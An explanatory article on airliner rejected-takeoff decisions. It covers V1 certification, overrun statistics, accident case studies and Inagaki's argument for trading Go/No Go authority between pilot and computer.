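# Who should decide to reject a takeoff: trading authority between pilot and computer

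## What has to be decided when an engine fails on the takeoff roll?

In a rejected takeoff (RTO), the crew abandons the takeoff during the roll and brakes the aircraft to a stop. The choice between continuing the takeoff (Go) and rejecting it (No Go) is called the Go/No Go decision. On an airliner the pilots make this decision, and when an engine fails at high speed they have a second or two to make it. Stopping too late can lead to an overrun, in which the aircraft runs off the far end of the runway. Continuing is also hazardous because the aircraft must accelerate, lift off and climb on the remaining thrust.

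Starting in 1997, Toshiyuki Inagaki, of the University of Tsukuba in Japan, used a probability model to argue that neither the pilot nor a computer should make this decision at every speed. His argument depends on very small differences in timing, so the way regulators and airlines have already arranged the decision matters a good deal.

### From brake release to liftoff

One pilot flies the aircraft and looks mostly outside, while the other monitors the instruments and calls out speeds. They set takeoff thrust as the aircraft begins to roll. For the first part of the run, a fault is a fairly small matter because the aircraft is slow and most of the runway is still ahead. Many operators set a threshold of 80 or 100 knots. Below it, the crew stops for any failure or warning. Above it, they stop only for an engine failure or something that affects safe handling, as the pilot James Albright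 explained in a 2019 article on his site Code7700.

Some seconds later the monitoring pilot calls "V1", the speed by which any rejection must have begun. The pilot flying then raises the nose and the aircraft leaves the ground. The hard Go/No Go decisions fall between the 80- or 100-knot line and the V1 call, and they get harder as V1 approaches. According to *Takeoff Safety*, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guide for pilots, a heavy jet near V1 typically covers 200 to 300 feet and gains 3 to 6 knots every second. To reject, the pilot applies full brakes, pulls the thrust levers back to idle and raises the speedbrakes, panels on the wing that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Starting a second or two late uses up several hundred more feet of runway.

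### What V1 means

V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can take the first stopping action and still stop within the distance given in the flight manual. It is also the lowest speed at which the pilot can continue the takeoff after an engine has just failed and still clear the end of the runway at the required height.

The US certification rules build the number up from an assumed failure. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.107* (2013), VEF is the speed at which the critical engine (broadly, the one whose loss does most harm) fails. V1 must then satisfy

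V1 ≥ VEF + ΔV

where ΔV is the speed that the aircraft gains, with that engine out, while the pilot recognises the failure and reacts. The reaction ends when the pilot takes the first action to stop. The 2024 edition of § 25.107 keeps this wording, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Standards* (2026) still list the section, along with § 25.109 on stopping distance.

The definition of V1 therefore includes a human reaction time. Manufacturers measure it in at least six test rejections. Because the test pilots know they are about to reject and an airline pilot does not, the calculation uses the measured time or one second, whichever is longer. The FAA's *Improved Standards for Determining Rejected Takeoff and Landing Performance* (1998), the rule that gave V1 its present definition, explains the reasoning.

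V1 determines two distances. The accelerate-stop distance is what the aircraft needs to accelerate to V1 and brake to a halt, plus a margin equal to two seconds' travel at V1. On a dry runway the calculation excludes reverse thrust, although pilots would normally use it. The accelerate-go distance is what the aircraft needs to accelerate, lose an engine just before V1, continue on the others and reach 35 feet above the runway. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.111 Takeoff path* requires the failed engine to remain inoperative for the rest of the takeoff, so the calculation cannot assume that it recovers.

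Choosing V1 means trading the distance needed to stop against the distance needed to continue the takeoff. A lower V1 reduces the stopping distance because the aircraft brakes from a lower speed, but a continued takeoff must then allow for an earlier engine failure and a longer run on reduced thrust. A higher V1 has the opposite effects. When the two distances are equal, engineers call that distance the balanced field length, and it is generally the shortest runway the aircraft can use at that weight.

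V1 therefore varies with the aircraft's weight, the flap setting, the runway length, the air temperature and the airport's altitude. Crews get it from charts, an onboard computer or their dispatchers. Most flights take off well below the maximum weight the runway allows, so the runway is usually longer than the calculation requires. Few operators tell their pilots how much longer, so the FAA guide recommends that pilots treat V1 as a limit no matter how much runway seems to remain.

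### The standard rule, and a common misreading of it

According to Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003), when an engine fails, the pilot rejects the takeoff if the speed is below V1. If the aircraft has already reached V1, the pilot continues the takeoff and then makes an emergency landing. The FAA guide allows a pilot to reject after V1 only if the pilot concludes that the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly.

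To reject a takeoff, a pilot must already have decided to stop and begun moving a hand or foot by V1. *Mentor Matters*, a 2020 column from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), describes a widespread but mistaken belief that V1 is the highest speed at which an engine can fail and the pilot can still properly abort. A pilot who starts to decide at V1 will start to brake at a higher speed, and if the aircraft is as heavy as the runway permits, the FAA guide calls an overrun "virtually assured".

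Regulators caused much of the confusion. The American rules of 1957 called V1 the critical engine failure speed, other texts called it the engine failure recognition speed, and a 1978 amendment called it the takeoff decision speed. The FAA deleted "takeoff decision speed" in 1998 because it can mean the start of the decision or the end of it, but people still use it. Even the Dutch Safety Board put it in the title of a report on a high-speed RTO, as the Flight Safety Foundation pointed out, though the report itself gave the current definition. Albright suggests "action speed", which is more accurate.

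The FAA intends the two-second margin in the accelerate-stop distance to cover the physical actions of stopping, which an airline pilot taken by surprise will perform more slowly than a test pilot. The margin can also be mistaken for extra time to decide. Code7700 gives the example of a Gulfstream GV business jet at maximum weight, on a runway exactly as long as the balanced field length, with a top speed of 130 knots. If the pilot begins the stop right at V1 and does everything promptly, the aircraft stops with a little over 400 feet of runway left. If the pilot begins two seconds later, it needs 500 feet more and runs off the runway.

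Several commenters on the 1998 rule thought one second was too short for an average pilot to recognise a failure and react, and one submitted a detailed study of reaction times in RTO accidents. The FAA disagreed, saying it already lengthens the times from flight tests to allow for surprise.

The dispute matters most for a failure shortly before V1. Suppose an engine fails two seconds before V1 and the pilot needs three seconds to act, by which time the aircraft has passed V1. On a runway with no length to spare, stopping now risks an overrun. The standard rule is to continue, but the engine failed earlier than the calculation assumed, so the aircraft will cross the end of the runway somewhat below 35 feet.

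### Four tasks in one or two seconds

Inagaki breaks the pilot's job into four tasks. The pilot must notice the engine failure alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it warrants rejecting the takeoff and, if so, begin stopping the aircraft by pulling back the throttles of all the engines. The pilot has one or two seconds to do all four.

The analysis is the step most likely to go wrong. A sensor triggers the alert when it detects an engine failure, but the alert can be false. Other events, such as a bird strike, a blown tyre or an engine fire with or without loss of thrust, can also produce symptoms much like those of a failed engine. With little time and incomplete information, a pilot may not determine in time whether the alert is true. In Inagaki's model, this is "hesitation", which is different from deciding wrongly.

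Crews can agree beforehand on how to break such a deadlock. In one of the sample briefings in the FAA guide, the captain says the crew will continue the takeoff if they are still unsure whether an engine has failed 5 knots before V1. At an acceleration of 3 to 6 knots per second, that cut-off comes roughly one or two seconds before V1. The agreement makes Go the decision in doubtful cases, but a pilot still has to notice the speed and keep to it.

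### Who decides now

Authority is the power to make the decision and have it carried out. Code7700 describes three ways operators divide it between the two pilots. At many major airlines, only the captain may reject a takeoff, and the first officer is limited to announcing the problem. At some airlines, including many regional ones, a first officer who is flying may also decide to reject. A few airlines, and most business-jet operators with experienced crews, let either pilot call for the stop, and the other must comply.

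To estimate the delay from captain-only authority, Albright allows one second each for noticing, calling out, judging and acting. If the captain is flying and sees the trouble through the windscreen, the stop begins after two seconds, or three if the first officer has to report it from the instruments. If the first officer is flying and sees something outside that the captain misses while looking at the instruments, the exchange takes five seconds, in which a heavy jet near V1 covers 1,000 feet or more. These figures are an experienced pilot's illustrations, not measurements, and he grants that the captain might spot the problem just as quickly or act while calling out. They still show that who has the authority to stop affects how soon the brakes come on, even without a computer.

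In all three arrangements, a human decides whether to reject the takeoff. The aircraft supplies alerts, and many aircraft apply the brakes automatically after the pilot has made that decision and closed the thrust levers.

Responsibility, unlike authority, means being answerable for the result. The captain has ultimate responsibility for the flight under all of these arrangements, even those that let a first officer reject the takeoff without asking. Airlines have therefore already separated authority from responsibility to some extent, though only between two people. Giving authority to a machine separates them further, because a machine cannot be answerable for anything.

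### Sharing, trading and the ten levels

People and computers can divide work by sharing it or by trading it, a distinction Inagaki takes from the American engineer Thomas Sheridan. They share when both work on the same function at the same time, as when a driver turns the wheel and power steering adds force. They trade when only one of them does the job at a given moment and control can pass to the other. Airline pilots trade control with the automation on every flight. They usually steer and manage the climb themselves during takeoff, often hand both jobs to the automation in cruise, and may take one back for the descent.

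Trading authority requires deciding who orders the handover, which sharing can leave vague. In cruise, the pilot orders it and has time to think first, but during a takeoff roll the pilot may have no time to consider whether to hand the decision over. In Inagaki's proposal, human and computer trade the authority to make the Go/No Go decision.

Sheridan and William Verplank devised a scale in 1978 that engineers use to describe how much of a decision a computer has taken over. Inagaki uses a simplified version with ten levels of automation.

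| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it so decides |
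| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human |

The airliner's collision-avoidance system works at level 4. When it advises a climb, for instance, the pilots have five seconds to begin it, but they may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong.

The important step here is from level 5 to level 6. Up to level 5, the computer acts only with a human's consent, so the human remains the final authority. At level 6, the computer acts unless the human objects. If the computer proposes to reject the takeoff and a hesitating pilot does not respond, at level 5 the thrust stays on and the takeoff continues, while at level 6 the computer brakes the aircraft.

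Human-centred automation, the principle that the human must keep final authority over the automation, rules out levels 6 and above. Inagaki calls the principle reasonable but doubts that it always holds. He cites William Rouse's 1988 observation that people need help most when they are overloaded, and that they then have little attention left for telling a machine to help.

Inagaki's alternative, situation-adaptive autonomy, lets final authority pass between human and computer depending on the situation. During takeoff, the pilot has authority while the speed is far below V1, and the computer has it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, who decides depends on the circumstances.

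## How well do pilots make the decision?

Accident records and simulator experiments both provide evidence on whether pilots hesitate just before V1, as Inagaki expects they may. The accident records are much fuller, but almost all of them describe cases that went wrong.

### How often a rejection ends in an overrun

By the end of 2003, when the FAA guide's figures stop, Western-built jets had made about 430 million takeoffs. Nobody keeps complete records of rejected takeoffs, so the guide estimates from documented cases that crews reject one takeoff in 3,000, or 143,000 in all. More than 75% of rejections begin at 80 knots or less, and these almost never cause an accident. About 2% begin above 120 knots, which is one in every 150,000 takeoffs. A short-haul pilot with 80 departures a month would need more than 150 years to make that many takeoffs.

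In *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?*, van Es (2010) of the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR used pilots' own reports and found a higher rate, one RTO in 1,800 takeoffs. Almost 90% of those rejections began below 100 knots, so fast rejections are rare in both sources.

Of the estimated 143,000 rejections, 97, or about one in 1,500, ended in an overrun. The FAA classes 57 of these as accidents, which killed more than 400 people, and 40 as serious incidents that would probably have been accidents if the ground past the runway had been more hazardous. The overruns came mainly from the fastest rejections. If all 97 had begun above 120 knots, about one in 30 rejections at those speeds would have ended in an overrun.

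Van Es instead selected 135 accidents and serious incidents in which the crew began to stop after V1. The sample includes turboprops and smaller jets. In 90% of the cases the aircraft did not stop on the runway.

| Study | Period | Cases | Stop begun after V1 | Takeoff could or should have continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 1959–2003 | 97 overruns | 55% | about 52% |
| van Es | 1980–1993 | 63 accidents and serious incidents | all | 51% |
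| van Es | 1994–2008 | 72 accidents and serious incidents | all | 44% |

(The split into 63 and 72 cases follows from the published percentages.)

The last column depends on hindsight. Most of the pilots thought they were making the right decision, and nobody can be certain what would have happened if they had continued. About a third of the rejections in each of van Es's periods were correct even though they began after V1, so a rule of never stopping after V1 would have been wrong in those cases. OPSGROUP, which publishes safety information for flight crews, cites the 2017 accident of an MD-83 airliner as an example of a correct rejection above V1.

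Engine trouble prompted only about a fifth of the 97 overruns. In a Boeing count of 94 RTO accidents and incidents from 1959 to 1999, engines accounted for 21% and tyres and wheels for another 21%, according to *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2010), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. Inagaki's model deals with engine failure alerts, so it doesn't cover most of these accidents.

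Engine trouble, however, makes up a larger share of the reasons for mistaken rejections. In 1994–2008 it accounted for 18% of the reasons for the late rejections van Es studied, but 31% of the reasons for those that should not have happened. For 1980–1993 the figures were 23% and 50%. The comparison is rough because a case could have more than one reason, but it suggests that pilots who stopped after V1 for engine trouble were usually wrong to do so.

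These percentages don't measure how often pilots make the wrong decision. When a crew loses an engine near V1, continues and lands, the result is a delay and perhaps an internal report. According to the FAA guide, such takeoffs rarely become known outside the airline. The accident files therefore can't show how many times pilots correctly continued for each mistaken rejection.

Judging from the files, serious errors at high speed are nearly always decisions to stop when the crew should have continued. Reviewers found virtually no revenue flight in which the crew chose Go and the aircraft then could not fly.

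### How long pilots take

In 1970 Qantas tested pilots in a simulator without telling them that an engine would fail just before V1. According to van Es's summary, someone called out the failure within two seconds in 86% of cases. The pilot reacted within two seconds of the call in 65% of cases, took two to four seconds in 18%, and took more than four in 17%. Certification sets a one-second minimum for the whole sequence, so in about a third of cases the reaction to the call alone took at least twice that minimum.

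Van Es also lists times from five RTO accidents. The intervals from recognition to call and from call to action add up to 0.8, 2.1, 3, 4 and 4 seconds. Accidents are a biased sample too, since pilots who act promptly are less likely to have one. Still, the times are close to those from the simulator.

An experiment that Harris and Khan of Cranfield published in 2003 supports Inagaki more directly. Experienced airline pilots rejected takeoffs in a simple Boeing 747 simulator when someone called for a stop at various speeds. Their mean response time fell as speed increased, then rose again as the aircraft approached V1, which was 141 knots. The pilots responded to a call and did not have to diagnose anything, so the experiment did not measure hesitation in Inagaki's sense. It does show that pilots can respond more slowly at the speeds where they have the least time.

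### What a two-second delay costs

Suppose an aircraft reaches V1 at 250 feet per second (148 knots) while gaining 6.75 feet per second (4 knots) every second. This speed and acceleration are within the FAA guide's ranges for a heavy jet. The braking rate, assumed for illustration, is 10 feet per second squared, about a third of the acceleration of gravity.

If the pilot starts to stop two seconds after V1, the aircraft first covers

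250 × 2 + ½ × 6.75 × 2² ≈ 514 feet

and reaches 263.5 feet per second. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so stopping from there takes

(263.5² − 250²) ÷ (2 × 10) ≈ 347 feet

more than stopping from V1. The delay therefore uses about 860 feet of runway, and two-fifths of that comes from the extra speed.

On a runway with no length to spare, the aircraft would cross the far end at √(2 × 10 × 860), or 131 feet per second (about 78 knots). This assumes the pilot uses the whole two-second certified margin to close the throttles and raise the speedbrakes. A pilot who acts as quickly as a test pilot saves about 500 feet and crosses the end at about 50 knots. Boeing's training video, which the NTSB report describes, gives 50 to 70 knots for the same two-second delay. Most takeoffs have spare runway, so the same lapse is often harmless.

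### Fukuoka, 1996

On 13 June 1996 a Garuda Indonesia DC-10 with 275 people on board began its takeoff for Bali from a dry, 2,800-metre runway at Fukuoka in Japan. V1 was 149 knots. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's official report, *航空事故調査報告書* (1997), gives the flight recorder's data second by second.

The first officer called V1 and, two seconds later, "Rotate". The right-hand engine failed between one and five seconds after the V1 call, as the aircraft was leaving the ground. Six seconds after the V1 call, the aircraft was 9 feet up and the captain began to push the nose down. About a second later, the other two engines began to lose speed, and the flight engineer called an engine failure but named the wrong engine.

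Airspeed peaked at 172 knots, 23 knots above V1. The aircraft ran off the runway, struck the embankment of a road and came to rest about 620 metres past the runway's end, where it burned. Three passengers died. Sixteen others and both pilots suffered serious injuries.

The captain told investigators the aircraft did not seem to be climbing. He felt it lose a few knots, heard a thud and sensed the thrust fall. He felt intuitively that they would hit buildings if they continued. He said he would have continued if the aircraft had fully lifted off. He did not hear the flight engineer's call and recalled no abnormal indication.

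So the captain acted fairly quickly on a mistaken belief about whether the aircraft could fly, rather than hesitating over an alert. According to a manual page that the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission appended to its report, a pilot who loses an engine after V1 should rotate normally and climb away. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reported that the commission called the captain's judgement "inadequate".

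### Columbia, 2008

A Learjet 60 overran the runway at Columbia, South Carolina, on 19 September 2008 after its tyres failed during takeoff. The operator had let them become severely underinflated. There was no engine failure. According to the NTSB, a loud rumbling began about 1.5 seconds after the first officer called V1, as the first tyre came apart, with about 6,100 feet of runway remaining.

The first officer said "go" within half a second and then repeated it. The captain, who was flying, asked "go?" and reduced power for about a second, increased it for about a second, then reduced it again. About five seconds after the noise began, she said they were not going.

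The captain selected reverse thrust, and at first it worked. But tyre fragments had damaged the sensors or wiring that detected whether the aircraft was on the ground. The electronics switched to their airborne setting, stowed the thrust reversers and raised the engines to nearly takeoff power while she was still commanding full reverse. The aircraft crossed a road beyond the airport and hit an embankment. Both pilots and two of the four passengers died.

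The NTSB named the operator's tyre maintenance and the captain's decision to reject after V1 as probable causes, and the design of the thrust reverser system as a contributing factor. Investigators considered whether she had stopped because she thought the aircraft was out of control. They concluded that she had not, partly because she had steered it straight again after the first tyre failed and partly because her question and brief increase in power suggested that she was still considering Go.

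Before takeoff she had wrongly briefed that the crew would stop for a major failure between V1 and V2, the higher speed the aircraft needs for its initial climb. The NTSB concluded that she probably misspoke, since nobody had trained her to stop at those speeds.

### Three kinds of error

A pilot can misread the situation, decide too late, or apply the wrong rule for the speed. Accidents often involve more than one of these errors, but each needs a different remedy.

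Like the Fukuoka captain, the captain of a Boeing 747 at Frankfurt in 1993 misread the situation, in a case van Es describes. He saw two buzzards over the runway, then heard a loud bang and believed he had lost two engines, but the birds had damaged only one. He rejected the takeoff at 177 knots, above V1, and steered onto soft ground to avoid hitting the landing-system equipment past the runway. Pilots may stop after V1 if the aircraft is unsafe to fly, but they have little information about what an unsafe aircraft feels like. Another captain at Frankfurt, who had never felt such strong vibration, stopped because of a burst tyre.

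In one overrun in the FAA guide, the captain rejected the takeoff late. The crew noticed a vibration at 120 knots. It grew worse, and four to eight seconds passed before the captain began to stop, just after V1. Two tyres had failed. The aircraft left the runway at 35 knots and stopped with its nose in a swamp. If the captain had acted on the first vibration, he would have had more runway left and less speed to lose.

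The accident figures do not show how often crews hesitate in the way Inagaki describes. Van Es found that in 11% of the late rejections from 1994 to 2008, the crew decided before V1 but acted after it. In the other 89%, the crew decided after V1. That 89% includes crews who hesitated in Inagaki's sense, spending the last seconds before V1 working out what was wrong, but also crews whose trouble began after V1.

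Pilots can apply the wrong rule even when they know what the fault is. In another case from the FAA guide, the copilot's side window came open four knots above V1. The crew rejected the takeoff, and the aircraft overran the runway, hit a blast fence and caught fire. An open window is noisy and alarming, but it seldom stops an aircraft from flying. The Columbia captain also stopped when the rule was to continue, but she did not know what had failed.

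### Has training reduced the errors?

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that the industry noticed these errors long ago and has tried to correct them. After a series of takeoff accidents, the FAA and industry set up a task force in 1989, and Boeing led the work on a *Takeoff Safety Training Aid*, released in 1993. The FAA guide is the training aid's section for pilots. US airlines adopted the package within a few years, and the FAA (2016) still recommended it in a safety alert.

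Late rejections became rarer. The rate of accidents and serious incidents per takeoff in van Es's sample was about 25% lower in 1994–2008 than in 1980–1993. The two older counts also suggest a decline. Boeing listed 94 events up to 1999, and the FAA guide listed 97 up to 2003. If the lists used the same criteria, only three events were added in four years, compared with about sixteen expected at the long-run rate.

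It is harder to show that training was responsible. Van Es points out that engines, tyres and maintenance may also have improved, and that most modern aircraft suppress minor warnings from about 80 knots until they are well into the climb. Better training should also reduce the share of rejections that are mistaken, because it should prevent mistaken rejections and leave justified ones alone. The share judged mistaken in the study fell from 51% to 44%, but the share without a verdict rose from 16% to 24%. Among cases with a verdict, the mistaken share hardly changed, from about 60% in the earlier period to 58% in the later one. That small change is at least as consistent with fewer burst tyres and distracting warnings as with better decisions.

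Training may be part of the problem. Simulator sessions usually present an engine failure, which is the easiest case to recognise and has the clearest rule. In 2010, a Boeing 737 first officer rejected a takeoff above V1 at Eindhoven, believing the aircraft was unsafe to fly. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Dutch investigators neither faulted nor condoned his decision. They concluded that engine failures account for less than a quarter of the reasons for rejected takeoffs and that pilots do not train for the rest, according to SKYbrary's *B738, Eindhoven Netherlands, 2010*.

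The Columbia captain had passed a proficiency check on the Learjet 60 five weeks before the accident. Her simulator training had included rejected takeoffs and engine failures at V1, but the NTSB found the industry's training for tyre failures inadequate.

Captain-only authority has some experimental support. In a Boeing simulator study that Roberson and Shontz published in 1992, crews had the least runway left when the first officer both called for the stop and carried it out. Boeing recommended that captains do both, and many airlines now require it. Van Es is cautious about this result because only six trials had the first officer do both, an experienced Boeing captain acted as the first officer, and all the tests used one aircraft type. Boeing later ran more tests with airline crews, including real first officers, and the results made it more confident in the procedure.

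The study compared ways of carrying out a stop, not how well pilots decide whether to stop. Captain-only authority would not have prevented the accidents at Fukuoka or Columbia, because in both the captain was flying and made the decision, though at Columbia the first officer gave the right answer.

There may be some errors that neither remedy can prevent. On 28 June 2024, the first officer of a Boeing 777 taking off from London Gatwick heard the automated V1 call and pulled back the thrust levers instead of moving his hand to the control column. He briefly pushed them forward again, then rejected the takeoff. The aircraft stopped with about 700 metres of runway left and had a brake fire, according to a SKYbrary account quoted by Masson in *Any rejected takeoff from above V1 is a potential overrun*. The first officer was experienced on the type and could not explain his actions.

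## Why not let the computer decide every time?

To apply the standard rule, a computer would need to detect only whether an engine has failed and whether the aircraft has reached V1. If an engine failed below V1, it would close the throttles and brake. From V1 onwards, it would leave the thrust on. A programmer could write this in a few lines. A computer that did this without input from the pilots would be at level 7 or above on Sheridan's scale.

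### The case for full automation

The computer's main advantage is time. In the earlier example of an engine that fails two seconds before V1, a pilot who needs three seconds to act would start braking one second after V1, while a computer that needs a tenth of a second would start almost two seconds before it. In a heavy jet, the computer would apply the brakes about 700 feet earlier on the runway and at a lower speed.

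A computer is also consistent. It would not waver between Go and No Go, as the captain at Columbia did, or reach for the wrong lever, as the first officer at Gatwick did. Engineers could run the same software through thousands of simulated failures before anyone flew with it. And at Fukuoka, where the captain rejected the takeoff after the DC-10 had left the ground, the rule immediately gives the right answer, which is to continue.

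Inagaki's 2003 chapter reproduces a list, edited by Paul Fitts in 1951, of what people and machines each do better. Inagaki treats it cautiously, since critics find it too general and a person's advantage can disappear under time pressure. But the list supports the case for automation, because it rates machines better at responding quickly to signals, applying force precisely and reasoning deductively, and the Go/No Go rule is a deduction from two facts. There is also a military precedent in the Aegis system on warships, which has a fully automatic mode for defending the ship because an operator may not complete the required actions in time.

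Inagaki still rejects full automation, partly because computers fail. The hardware can break and the software can contain errors. If the pilots have to watch the computer throughout the takeoff in case it fails, that adds to their work. Even a computer that works perfectly can make the wrong decision if its data is wrong, such as a false alert or an incorrect V1, or if its rule does not cover the situation.

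### False and ambiguous alerts

Software has to infer an engine failure from some combination of readings, because no single instrument measures it. Sensors on a jet engine measure its shaft speeds, the pressure ratio across it (a guide to thrust) and the temperature of its exhaust gas. When an engine stops producing thrust, the shaft speeds and the pressure ratio fall. The exhaust temperature drops if the flame has gone out, but it can rise sharply if the airflow through the compressor breaks down. The aircraft swings towards the failed engine, and the crew may hear a bang. A broken sensor or wire can produce some of the same readings as a failed engine.

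Other events can resemble an engine failure. A burst tyre makes a bang, shakes the aircraft and pulls it to one side, and pieces of rubber may enter an engine. A bird can briefly disturb the airflow through an engine before the engine recovers. In a fire, the heat detectors around the engine may trigger a warning while the engine still delivers full thrust. Each of these events may or may not justify a stop, and a computer would have the same second or two as the pilot to tell them apart.

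An event can also damage the sensors or their wiring, as the tyre fragments did at Columbia. The software there wrongly registered the aircraft as airborne and stowed the thrust reversers, as its logic required.

Designers already delay some alerts during takeoff. In an example from Inagaki, sensors detect an engine fire, but the fire bell doesn't ring until the aircraft reaches a set height, such as 400 feet, or a set time, such as 25 seconds, has passed since V1. This keeps a true but badly timed alert from prompting a stop, though it doesn't address false alerts.

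### Why a good detector can still be wrong most of the time

How far a computer should trust an alert depends on how often engines really fail, as well as on the quality of the detector. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(failure | alert) = P(alert | failure) × P(failure) ÷ P(alert)

where P(alert) counts both true and false alerts.

Suppose, for illustration, that an engine fails between 120 knots and V1 in one takeoff in a million, and that a detector catches 99% of these failures. The detector also gives a false alert in that speed range in one takeoff in 100,000, so it stays silent in 99.999% of takeoffs without a failure.

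In 100 million takeoffs there are 100 real failures, and the detector catches 99. It also gives about 1,000 false alerts. The probability that any one alert is true is therefore

99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

and ten of every eleven alerts are false.

| False alerts | True alerts per 100 million takeoffs | False alerts per 100 million takeoffs | Chance that an alert is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 takeoffs | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
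| 1 in 1 million | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99 | 10 | 91% |

Catching the one failure in a hundred that the detector misses would hardly help, because the share of alerts that are true would still be 9%. That share depends mainly on the false alert rate, which has to be well below the rate of real failures before most alerts are true.

The FAA guide estimates one rejection above 120 knots in every 150,000 takeoffs, or about 670 in 100 million, for all causes together. A computer that acted on every alarm from the detector in the first row would add about 1,000 unnecessary stops to those 670.

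False alerts after V1 would do no harm, because the computer continues the takeoff whether the alert is true or false. If one occurs before V1, the aircraft should be able to stop on the runway, since V1 is calculated to allow this. But the calculation assumes that the brakes, tyres and runway surface are as expected, and a maximum-effort stop from high speed places heavy demands on all three. Most of the 1,000 stops would end in hot brakes and a delay, but a few might end worse. Whether catching the 99 real failures justifies those stops depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which Inagaki's expected-loss model is designed to calculate.

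The pilot sees the same alert that the computer would act on, with the same odds that it is false, so false alerts do not automatically favour letting the pilot decide. The pilot may also notice that the aircraft did not swing or that the thrust feels normal, which is useful evidence, but has very little time to use it.

### The right rule and the wrong speed

A computer can measure airspeed precisely and still compare it with the wrong number. On the night of 20 March 2009, Emirates flight 407, an Airbus A340 with 275 people on board, was preparing to leave Melbourne for Dubai. The first officer typed a takeoff weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9 into the laptop that calculated the takeoff speeds. Investigators later entered both weights into one of the aircraft's laptops, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011).

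| Result from the laptop | With 262.9 tonnes | With 362.9 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 143 knots | 149 knots |
| Speed at which to raise the nose | 145 knots | 161 knots |
| Initial climb speed (V2) | 154 knots | 173 knots |
| Assumed air temperature | 74°C | 43°C |

The last row affects thrust. Crews often take off with less than full thrust to reduce engine wear. On this aircraft, they do this by entering an air temperature higher than the real one, and the higher the temperature they enter, the less thrust the engines produce. The typing error therefore gave the crew speeds that were too low and too little thrust to reach them in the expected distance.

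The crew missed several chances to catch the mistake. They left out a spoken comparison of the two weights, probably because of distractions in the cockpit. Later the first officer read the weight from the flight plan as 326.9 tonnes, then changed this to 362.9, and altered the written figure because he thought he had copied it down wrongly. A final check compared another speed that depends on weight. The laptop gave 225 knots and the aircraft's own computer gave 265, but the two should have agreed within 2 knots. The captain accepted the 265. The ATSB suggests that he may have overlooked the difference because both numbers ended in 5.

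When the first officer pulled back to raise the nose, the aircraft responded sluggishly, struck its tail and stayed on the ground. The captain selected full thrust, and three seconds later the A340 lifted off, having run off the end of the runway. It hit a light and several antennae before it climbed away. The crew returned and landed safely.

No engine failed at Melbourne, so a computer enforcing the Go/No Go rule would not have acted. If one had failed at 142 knots, the computer would have rejected the takeoff because V1 was set at 143, but the aircraft would have had 38% more energy and been much farther down the runway than the calculation assumed. If the failure had come at 144 knots, the computer would have continued on three engines set to too little thrust, at least 17 knots below the proper speed for raising the nose. The captain's remedy was to add thrust, which the rule does not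 cover because it only determines when to stop and when to continue.

V1 is a speed, so it indicates how much runway is left for stopping only if the aircraft accelerates as planned. The distance needed to reach a speed v at a steady acceleration a is v² ÷ 2a, so an aircraft that accelerates 20% less than planned uses 25% more runway to reach the same V1. At the time of the accident, the A340's crew had no instrument that compared actual with required acceleration. They had to judge it by feel, which is unreliable because weights and thrust settings vary so much from flight to flight.

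Errors like this one have happened repeatedly. The ATSB counted 31 occurrences involving wrong takeoff data in the 20 years to 2009, and thought the true number was probably higher. The worst killed all seven crew of a Boeing 747 freighter at Halifax, Canada, in 2004. At Auckland in 2003, the crew of another 747 wrote down a takeoff weight of 247,400 kilograms instead of 347,400 and took off using speeds about 20 knots different from those their flight management computer had calculated. The computer accepted the crew's figures without alerting them to the difference.

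### An aircraft that would not fly

On 8 March 2017 a Boeing MD-83, operating as Ameristar flight 9363 with 116 people on board, began its takeoff from Ypsilanti, Michigan. It had been parked for two days beside a large hangar in gusts of up to 55 knots. That was below the 65 knots that would have required an inspection, but the hangar broke the wind into eddies that slammed the elevators up and down. The elevators are the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose. A linkage on the right elevator went past its normal limit and locked, jamming the elevator in the nose-down position.

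The pilots could not have found this out before takeoff. On the MD-83, the control column moves small tabs on the elevators, and the airflow over the tabs moves the elevators. The tabs worked normally during the check on the ground.

V1 was 139 knots. Because of the wind, the crew had agreed to raise the nose slightly later than usual, and the call to do so came six seconds after the V1 call. The captain pulled back, then pulled harder, but the nose did not rise. He rejected the takeoff 12 seconds after the aircraft reached V1, at a peak airspeed of 173 knots. The pilot beside him, an instructor, objected to aborting above V1, but did not take control and helped him stop. The aircraft left the pavement at about 100 knots, crossed the grass and stopped at a raised road. One passenger had a minor injury.

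The NTSB judged the captain's decision "both quick and appropriate". To stop on the pavement, he would have had to start braking four seconds earlier, when he had been pulling back for only three seconds. On the previous flight, the same aircraft had taken about three seconds to begin responding to a normal pull, so he could not yet have known that anything was wrong. The investigators also praised the instructor for not taking control to continue the takeoff, which could have been catastrophic.

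If an automatic Go rule had acted only on engine failure alerts, the computer would not have intervened, and the captain could have stopped as he did. But the decision would not have been fully automated, because he would have kept the authority to reject. If the computer had sole authority and ignored the thrust levers, it would have left the power on, because the speed was above V1 and both engines were running. When the captain braked, about 1,800 feet of pavement remained, which the aircraft would have covered in about six and a half seconds. It would then have reached the grass at a groundspeed of at least 163 knots, with at least two and a half times the energy it actually had there.

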